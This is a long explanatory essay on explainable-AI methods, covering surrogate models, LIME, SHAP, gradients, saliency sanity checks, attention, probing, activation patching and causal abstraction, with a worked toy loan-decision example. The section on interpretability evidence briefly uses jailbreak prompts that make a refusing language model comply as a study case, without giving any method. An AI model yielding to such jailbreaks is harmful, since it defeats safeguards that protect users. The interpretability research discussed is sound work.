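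This is a strong argument against relying on a global surrogate. If a short tree matched the lender's model on every possible application, the lender might as well use the tree, though that would be a reason to retire the model rather than a fault in the explanation. The argument does not work against explanations that cover less. "Without your late payments, the model would have approved you" is true even though it leaves out every applicant but Ana and so could never replace the model. The lender can also check this claim by running the model again, so Ana does not have to rely on an average rate of agreement.

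Rudin's more serious objection applies even when a surrogate's outputs match the original model's almost perfectly. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate such a model quite accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because someone is black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias, because it fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. According to Rudin, it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

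She proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems right for any surrogate fitted only to existing records. The "P or H" rule accurately summarises whom the lender's model refuses, but the journalist wanted that pattern explained.

The first premise covers two different faults. A tree that checks late payments and then debt uses the same features as the lender's model but in different steps, so it meets the input-dependence version of the causal-connection criterion but fails the internal-path version. The "P or H" rule fails both versions because it also uses the wrong feature.

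Surrogates do better on the source version, but they reflect only the model's outputs on the queried inputs. If the lender retrained its model and those outputs changed, a new surrogate would differ from the old one. But if the lender switched to a model that used postcodes instead of late payments, a surrogate fitted to the records would stay the same, because the outputs on those records would not change.

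### Idealised models in science

The third premise is the most open to doubt, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its particles never interacted. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the relationship. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an idealisation. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that methods like LIME idealise a learned model in the same way.

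The argument rests on three similarities between stand-in models and the idealised models used in science. First, both are simple enough for people to grasp, as a short linear formula is when compared with a neural network. Second, both show users which factors make no important difference. The gas law does this by setting interactions between particles to zero, and LIME does it by greying out part of an image. Third, both isolate one pattern among many. Biologists have explained why vampire bats share food by using a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see how a bat benefits in the long run from feeding others that will later feed it. Similarly, an applicant is interested in a few features she might change, not in everything that happens inside the network.

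This is enough to refute the third premise as a general principle. A surrogate can help people understand a model even if it uses a different algorithm and is sometimes wrong. This does not show that any particular surrogate succeeds. Physicists can calculate the effect of the interactions by adding successive corrections to the gas law, and these corrections are tiny under the right conditions. With LIME, by contrast, a low weight is often the only evidence that a feature is unimportant. Ben's late payments had a weight of 0.02 in a narrow neighbourhood, yet they were one of the two reasons for his refusal.

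### Sullivan's test

Some idealisations fail in science too. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The simplification made the calculations easier but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan wants a way to tell whether a surrogate is more like the gas law or the nitrogen model.

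Her procedure starts with the purpose of the explanation, then identifies the kind of idealisation and the standards it has to meet, and ends with what people actually see. She tries out the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, on which an idealisation may distort only factors that make no difference to the result. Let b be the model, e the surrogate and X the features of an input. She considers three ways to turn this standard into a rule:

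- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Removing those features from the input must leave the model's output unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

The "P or H" rule passes the map test if an analyst checks only the lender's records. It fails the elimination test for Ana, because it treats late payments as irrelevant and the model approves her when they are removed. The elimination test also reveals the mistake of treating both of Ben's problems as irrelevant, because removing them together reverses the decision.

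Elimination can miss unnecessary factors. An explanation that cites both Ana's late payments and her postcode passes, because the only feature it leaves out is debt, which she doesn't have. Strevens's account also requires the smallest set of factors that still produces the result, which excludes the postcode.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and similar methods are at serious risk of failing. In the tests she cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. She thinks a probability of 0.8 may be too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision, although a probabilistic standard could suit a developer looking for bugs. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, and inferred the risk from studies in which small changes to an input altered the explanation or researchers manipulated the explanation.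 Her conclusion therefore does not establish how often these methods fail. A lender could do part of the missing test by removing all the supposedly irrelevant features from an application and running the model again, though checking every combination of them would take longer.

The audience also matters. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down, but a loan applicant who sees a weight of zero will probably take it literally. Sullivan therefore wants explanations to make their limits clear. An explanation can mislead people even if nobody intended it to, so Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, separates unintentional from intentional deception.

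If no single surrogate passes, Sullivan suggests using several together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Someone would then have to decide how to combine conflicting results, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so she thinks this approach may suit engineers who audit models more than it suits the public. For Ben, narrow and wide versions of LIME would be useful together, because the narrow one would show that no single change helps and the wide one would show that his late payments and debt still matter.

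### Toy surrogates

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends very simple global surrogates without calling them idealisations in either usual sense. Scientists adopt some idealisations because the full calculation is too hard for now, and hope to remove them later. Removing a surrogate's simplifications, however, would only turn it back into the model that nobody could understand. Other idealisations, such as those Strevens describes, keep the true difference-makers and distort the rest. Páez says surrogates cannot be of this kind because many different ones can be equally accurate, and no known truth singles one out.

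The last claim seems too strong. Four rules fit the lender's records equally well, but the model depends on particular features, and two more queries were enough to identify them. Some surrogates do differ in ways that no query can detect, such as whether a tree checks debt or late payments first, but these differences do not affect what Ana or Ben should do.

Páez values a surrogate for what people can do with it. His main example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a more complicated model, which classed patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the original. In a user study, people correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a list of rules. This is good evidence that they could read the tree, but someone who reads it perfectly can still be wrong about the original model wherever the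 two disagree.

In his earlier *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argued that researchers should aim for understanding, because traditional explanations have to be true and nobody can meet that condition for opaque models. He thinks tools that are not entirely faithful to a model can still give people indirect access to facts about it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns that people may be unable to use a faithful explanation, and that an explanation they find helpful may have little to do with what the model did.

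Páez requires a surrogate to approximate the model's performance reasonably well, and he counts people as understanding a model only if they can work out what it would do in other circumstances. By this standard, a surrogate can be wrong about the model's internal steps and about inputs nobody is asking about, but it must be right about the changes a person is considering. Ana would therefore not understand the model if she relied on the "P or H" rule.

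## Feature scores and what they respond to

LIME's weights are one kind of feature attribution, a set of scores intended to show how much each input feature contributed to an output. Two other common kinds are gradient-based scores, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and Shapley values, which compare the model's expected output before and after each feature becomes known.

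### Gradients

The simplest gradient explanation is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the input and S is the model's score for one class, such as "cat". It gives each feature a number, the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes. For an image, software can display the numbers as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the largest gradients.

The lender's model adds L and H, so the gradient of its total is 1 for L, 1 for H and 0 for P for every applicant. This correctly shows that postcodes make no difference. But it gives Ana's debt the same score as her late payments, although her debt is low and did not produce her total. Her debt gets that score because the total would rise if her debt rose.

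Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, measures contributions relative to a baseline input x̄. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

If the baseline is an applicant with L, P and H all at 0, Ana's scores are 1 for L and 0 for the other two. If the baseline is Ben, her scores are 0 for L, 0 for P and −1 for H, because only her lower debt makes her total smaller than his. The baseline therefore has the same role as the foil in a why-question. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far an input was responsible for an output makes sense only after saying what the input should have been instead.

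### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)].

Here R runs through every order of revealing the features, S_R is the set revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The score is therefore the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) made these scores popular in machine learning.

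The lender's model cannot run on an application with blank entries, so an analyst has to fill them in. There are two main ways of doing this:

- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The analyst fills in the absent features from the records of people who share the known ones.
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The analyst fills them in from all the records, whatever the known features are.

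Count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The expected outputs for Ana are then as follows.

| Known about Ana | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| L = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P = 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| H = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L and P | 1 | 1 |
| L and H | 1 | 1 |
| P and H | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where P is known and L is not. Everyone in the records with P = 1 has paid late, so the expected output under the conditional method is a refusal. The interventional method sets P to 1 but still draws L from all the records, so half the resulting applicants have no late payments.

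The next table shows how much each feature changes the expected output in each of the six orders.

| Order | L, conditional | P, conditional | H, conditional | L, interventional | P, interventional | H, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, P, H | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| L, H, P | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| P, L, H | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| P, H, L | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |
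| H, L, P | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |
| H, P, L | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **−1/12** | **3/8** | **0** | **−1/8** |

Both sets of scores add up to 1/4, since 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/4 and 3/8 + 0 − 1/8 = 1/4. This is the difference between Ana's output, 1, and the average output, 3/4. But the conditional method assigns her postcode the same score as her late payments, even though the model does not use postcodes.

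The sum also shows that Shapley values explain why Ana's output is higher than average. But she asked why the model refused her rather than approving her, and she cannot learn from either set of scores that a clean payment record would have been enough. Ben's interventional scores are 1/8 for late payments, 1/8 for debt and 0 for his postcode. Both positive scores are reasonable shares of the credit, but he cannot tell from them that he has to fix both problems.

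### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues use an even smaller example, a model that outputs its first feature and ignores a second feature that always has the same value as the first. They conclude that the interventional method is the right one. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers someone enters into the program. Ana's postcode and her payment record may be connected in the world, but an analyst can change one entry on her form without changing the other. Only the entries cause the model's output, so an explanation of the output should break the connection between them.

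Janzing and colleagues explain that an unused feature can get credit because Shapley's theory guarantees a score of zero to a player who never contributes to the game v, not to a feature that the model f never uses. In the conditional game, revealing P contributes because it also reveals L. They add that SHAP's inventors proposed the conditional method but used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional method was the right one, and that researchers who tried to bring its values closer to the conditional ones were making them worse.

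In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both the conditional and the interventional method, for different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four features of people in an American health survey. Body mass index was not one of the four, but the conditional method gave it some credit because it is correlated with features that were. The interventional method gave it none.

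They then trained a model to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly that amount.

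The conditional method did better in a test about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model used some genes from correlated groups and left out others that mattered. The conditional scores found more of the 40 because they can also credit genes the model doesn't use. This helps a biologist who is choosing genes for further experiments and needs to know which ones affect the drug response, but the scores then don't show which genes the model used.

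For Ana's question, the input-dependence version of the causal-connection criterion favours the interventional method. The conditional scores might still help an auditor who suspects that a model is using other features as a substitute for race after its developers removed race from its inputs. The scores could show that race is predictable from the features the model uses.

The main objection to the interventional method is that it relies on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, as a surrogate trained on invented applicants does. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) still describes the choice between the interventional and conditional methods as unsettled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) matches the interventional method to debugging and the conditional method to measuring how informative a feature is in the observed data.

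Some researchers try to remove misleading correlations by inferring causes from the data. In *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025) infer a causal graph between the input features and each unit in a network's last hidden layer, and keep only the features with a direct link. Like the causal discovery method that Sani and colleagues used, their method would not work on the lender's records.

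Correlated features also make scores unstable when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated, and that switching to conditional scores does not help. If the lender retrained its model and the new one used P instead of L, a faithful ranking would have to change, even though every recorded applicant would get the same decision as before. The change would reflect a real difference between the two models rather than an error in the scores.

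### Scrambling the network

These disputes assume that the scores respond to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the saliency maps before and after. In one test they randomized the layers progressively, starting with those nearest the output, and in another they randomized one layer at a time. A map that hardly changes when the network has lost everything it learned cannot help anyone find out what the network learned.

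Plain gradients changed when parts of the network were made random, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

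Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of a bird was still recognisable in its map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. Someone who looked only at the map could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

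The test checks the source version of the criterion, and passing it is not enough. The tool that swapped the labels of L and H in Ana's case would pass, since its reports change when the model's weights change. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

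The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test on 28 images of methods including RISE, which scores parts of an image by masking them at random. RISE's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their rank correlation was −0.08, and the top tenth of their scores overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The cosine similarity was high because smooth maps are similar by that measure even when they highlight different parts of the image.

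Researchers now often use the test as one check among several. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied it to Integrated Gradients on a weather-forecasting network, using five sets of random weights. The random networks' explanations always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's. This is better evidence than a single comparison because the similarity among the random networks' explanations shows how much to expect from networks that have learned nothing.

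### Do explanations move with predictions?

Nobody deploys a network with random weights, so it would be more useful to know how explanations behave across networks that developers might really use. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, treated the two as joint effects of common causes. One cause is the input. The others are the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. The experiment worked like this:

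1. Choose an image x and two values, h and h′, of one hyperparameter.
2. Compare the predictions of networks trained with each value, Y_h(x) and Y_h′(x), and compare their explanations, E_h(x) and E_h′(x), in the same way. Average over the other hyperparameters.
3. Repeat this for many images and settings, and calculate how strongly the changes in predictions correlate with the changes in explanations.

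For each of four image datasets, Karimi and colleagues used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks. The networks all had the same random seed and the same architecture, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters. The explanation methods were gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image. For comparison, the researchers added an "Identity" explanation that repeats the prediction, so its correlation is 1. The correlations for the real methods reached only about 0.5.

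They also sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. The correlation rose with accuracy for gradients and Integrated Gradients, but they also report a fall among the most accurate 1 per cent. They tested how much of the hyperparameters' influence on an explanation passed through the prediction by shuffling the predictions, recomputing the explanations and measuring the influence that remained. By this measure, the gap between Identity and the real methods grew as the networks became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction.

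Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because people are more likely to deploy accurate networks. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the most accurate 1 per cent of their networks labelled only 50 to 57 per cent of the images correctly.

A bigger problem is their choice of ideal. If the lender switched to a model that used postcodes instead of late payments but gave Ana the same output, a good explanation of that output would change, while the Identity explanation would stay the same. Hyperparameters affect explanations by changing the weights, and an explanation of how a network reached its prediction should respond to the weights. Accurate networks tend to make the same predictions even if they rely on different features, so a low correlation could mean that the explanations are noisy or that they reflect real differences between the networks. The experiment does not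 distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that two networks' agreement on a label is poor evidence that their saliency maps will agree.

### An impossibility theorem

Even scores that respond to the model may not support the conclusions people draw from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output for some baseline, as Ana's Shapley values do. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

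The theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, for instance that a small rise in income would increase an applicant's chances or that it would reduce them. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
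- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the input with almost any simple behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, every way of using the score satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of accepting the second when it is true. In the worst case, no rule for interpreting the score beats a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both.

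Suppose a model rates applicants by income alone and gives one applicant 0.6. Completeness requires her income's score to equal 0.6 minus the average rating of the other people in the baseline. If that average is 0.6, her income scores 0, and if it is 0.2, her income scores 0.4. But we can't learn from that average whether a small pay rise would raise her rating. We could produce any score we liked by changing the model's ratings at incomes far from hers, without changing its ratings at incomes near hers.

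This is a worst-case result, and it does not prove that scores fail for the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether the scores could show which direction to change a feature in, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by running the network on 20 copies of an input, each with a different value of that feature.

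SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the networks there were simple, but no method did well on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, as expected, since a gradient measures the effect of small changes.

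Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model until the answer is clear. This can take many runs. Suppose one wants to know whether changing ten features by 5 per cent could move the output by more than 1 per cent. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would identify over 90 per cent of the models that are this sensitive and never flag one that isn't, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs. Answering Ana's question takes only one extra run, with L set to 0.

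Other impossibility results suggest different remedies. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when some features are correlated, scores for separate features can fail even for very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can succeed.

### Effects of concepts

When a model reads text, there is no entry for late payments that an analyst can switch from 1 to 0. People still want to know whether such a concept affected the output, and the words that express it may be scattered through a letter. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, measure a concept's causal effect as

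CaCE(T, t, t′) = E[f(X) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(X) | do(T = t)].

T is the concept, t and t′ are two of its values, and "do" means an intervention on the process that generates the texts. For a restaurant review, T might be the ambiance, and the intervention would change it from good to bad before anyone writes the review.

Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals have this property, and that no method using only observed data is guaranteed to have it. For any process that generates texts, they construct a slightly different one with a hidden common cause. Both processes produce the same observed texts, so the method gives the same ranking for both, but for some model the true order of the effects is reversed.

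The lender's records are a simple example of this problem, since a method based only on them must rank L and P the same way whichever one the model uses. The proof helps less in practice than it seems to, because it assumes that the approximate counterfactuals lead to the right expected predictions, and producing counterfactuals that good is the hard part.

Gat and colleagues tried two ways to approximate counterfactual texts. One asks a language model to rewrite a text with the concept changed, and the other, called matching, looks for an existing text that is similar except for the concept. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactuals, rewriting gave better explanations than matching.

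A benchmark needs known answers because, as Schuster and Boge warn, several methods can agree and still all be wrong. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) obtained known answers by defining the process that generates the texts. They wrote equations relating concepts such as gender, education and work experience, and had GPT-4o turn each set of values into a personal statement, an interview with a nurse or a post on a medical forum. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, recalculated the concepts that depend on it and regenerated the text with everything else fixed. They then ran a model on both texts to get the true effect of the change on its output.

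They tested eight methods on five models. For single predictions, the table gives the share of comparisons in which each method put two effects in the right order.

| Method | Average | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained on the same task | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching, using predicted concept values | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
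| Erasing the concept from the model's internal representations | 0.46 | 0.42 | not tested |

Rewriting had been the best approach on CEBaB, but on the new benchmark it did about as well as guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, whose edits served as the answers in CEBaB. The new benchmark may instead favour matching, which picks from texts that come from the invented process and so can benefit from the equations without knowing them. A language model has to guess how a change in one concept would alter the others.

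The benchmark's definition of an effect also includes the effects that concepts have on each other in the data. In the invented hiring data, gender affects an applicant's suitability only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change her education and experience, so gender could have an effect on the output of a model that doesn't use gender itself. This measure suits someone who wants to know how the model's decisions would differ between men and women. To find out whether the model responds to gender itself, an analyst has to change the gender in the text and keep the education and experience the same.

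## Explanations that look inside the model

Researchers have to examine the steps inside a model to meet the internal-path version of the causal-connection criterion, because experiments on the inputs cannot distinguish the lender's model from the program that checks late payments first.

Someone who has the model can inspect every step of its computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation graph, which records what each value is calculated from, as the full causal graph of how inputs become outputs. But for a large network, that graph is as unreadable as a list of all the parameters. Researchers therefore look for a few parts that account for a behaviour, and they need a way to check that those parts cause it.

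### Attention weights

Many networks that process text use a mechanism called attention. In a simple version, the network computes a list of numbers hₜ for each word t and gives each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1. It then calculates its output from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Developers often display the weights as a heatmap over the text, which can make the brightest words look like the reasons for the output.

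Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for a prediction. One of their networks gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative, and the heatmap of its attention weights highlighted the word "waste". They kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for very different attention weights that would give the same score, and found a set that highlighted "was" instead. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting words is a misleading way to explain the prediction, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for it.

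They also compared attention weights with gradients. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 for a network that reads the text in both directions before computing the weights, and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. In the first network, the numbers for "was" can already contain information about "waste". This probably explains much of the difference, and it means that a high weight on a word's position isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

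Jain and Wallace's conclusion about responsibility goes a little too far. If other weights would have given the same output, the actual weights were not necessary for it. Ben's late payments were not necessary for his refusal either, but they were still one of the reasons for it. The network did use information from the positions with high weights, although the heatmap doesn't show what that information was.

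Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation". According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The effect of changing the weights also depends on the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that random weights hardly affect text classification, but translation gets much worse if every word has the same weight. Most of the early studies used classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, so their results may not apply to models that generate text.

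Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) went further in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, arguing that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. *The elephant in the interpretability room* summarises their argument as saying that causal explanations require surgical interventions, and that nobody can change the attention in a deep network while keeping all the other variables the same.

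An intervention on a variable is allowed to change whatever depends on that variable, which also answers Grimsley's similar claim about single nodes. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed attention weights with fixed ones, which is an intervention as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines it. A more serious problem is that the network might never compute the substitute weights for any real text, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

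### Probes and ablation

A probe tests whether a network's internal values contain a particular piece of information:

1. Run the network on labelled inputs, such as reviews marked positive or negative.
2. Record the activations (the values of the units) at one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new inputs.

A network can contain information that it does not use. The lender's model reads P before multiplying it by 0, so a probe on its first step would recover every applicant's postcode, even though postcodes never affect a decision.

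Ablation tests whether the network relies on a component. A researcher measures the network's performance, sets the component's output to zero, and measures the performance again. Zero may be an unusual value for that component, so some researchers replace the output with its average over a dataset instead.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Michel and colleagues on BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads. Each head is a separate attention mechanism, and each layer runs several in parallel. Michel and colleagues tested the heads across several tasks and found that most contributed little. But a small effect doesn't prove that a head does nothing. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same thing, removing either one has little effect, while removing both has a large one.

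### A patching example

Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from a different run, instead of with zero or an average:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the value of a component.
2. Start a run on another input, the base, and overwrite the same component with the saved value.
3. Let the network recalculate everything that depends on that component.
4. Compare the output with the one the base input normally gets.

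The following example adapts one from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Suppose a network records whether an applicant has late payments in two units, A and B, and refuses the applicant if either unit is 1. Ana has late payments. Cara has none, and the network approves her. Both have low debt, so we can ignore debt here.

| Base | Values copied from the other applicant | A | B | Output |
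|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | none | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| Ana | A | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| Ana | B | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| Ana | A and B | 0 | 0 | approve |
| Cara | none | 0 | 0 | approve |
| Cara | A | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| Cara | B | 0 | 1 | refuse |

An engineer who copied only A from Ana's run into Cara's might report that A is the mechanism behind refusals, while one who copied only A in the other direction might report that A does nothing. Both would be wrong, because each unit is sufficient for a refusal and neither is necessary. Discovering this requires patching in both directions and also patching the two units together.

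### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually look for one in this way:

1. Choose a behaviour and a set of inputs that produce it.
2. Ablate or patch components, and discard those that make little difference.
3. Run the remaining part alone, and check that its outputs match the whole network's.
4. Work out what each remaining component computes.

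In the example with Ana and Cara, units A and B each reproduce every decision on their own. They are equally small, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't determine which one to report. It is therefore premature to talk about "the" circuit for a behaviour before anyone has looked for others.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. In causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as a correct description if interventions on its variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes interchange interventions as the core operation:

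1. Write down an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable.
2. Propose which part of the network stores that variable.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source.
4. Make the same swap in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

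IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[algorithm(b, s) = network(b, s)],

where b and s run over N inputs, and the term in the sum is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not.

Suppose the proposed algorithm counts an applicant's problems and refuses anyone with at least one. The lender's model passes the test because its total is that count. If we replace Ana's total with Cara's, both the algorithm and the model approve Ana.

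Suppose someone claims that the program that checks late payments first also uses this algorithm, and that the result of that check stores the count. Take an applicant whose only problem is high debt, and swap in Cara's value. The algorithm approves the applicant because the count is now 0. The program finds no late payments, then reads the debt and refuses the applicant. This one swap refutes the claim, even though the program and the algorithm give the same output for every ordinary application.

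### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests but can be made to comply by certain prompts, known as jailbreaks.

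| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | People can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks |
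| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work for other prompts |

Probes belong on the first rung, while ablation, patching and circuit discovery provide evidence on the second. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a patch that changes a behaviour on average, which people then describe as revealing "the" mechanism. The patch shows only that changing those components is sufficient to shift the output. Changing other components might have the same effect, and the behaviour might survive without these.

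A developer can check a counterfactual claim about specific activations by running the same prompt again with any random choices fixed, changing those activations and looking at the output. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic for claims of this kind. It is much harder to check the claim that a model would have refused if it had classified the request as harmful, because the developer must first know which activations correspond to that classification.

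Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. About half could be read as stronger than the paper's method supported. That proportion depends partly on how they interpreted words such as "encodes", which many researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

### Labels for neurons

Researchers also attach verbal labels to individual units, or to features extracted from groups of units. They often judge a label by how well it predicts when the unit or feature activates on new text, which provides only correlational evidence.

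In the lender's records, the label "lives in a marked postcode" perfectly predicts the value of a unit that stores L. But the unit's value stays the same when we change P and leave L alone, so the label is wrong. Even the correct label, "has late payments", describes only what activates the unit. We have to overwrite the unit's value to find out how it affects the output.

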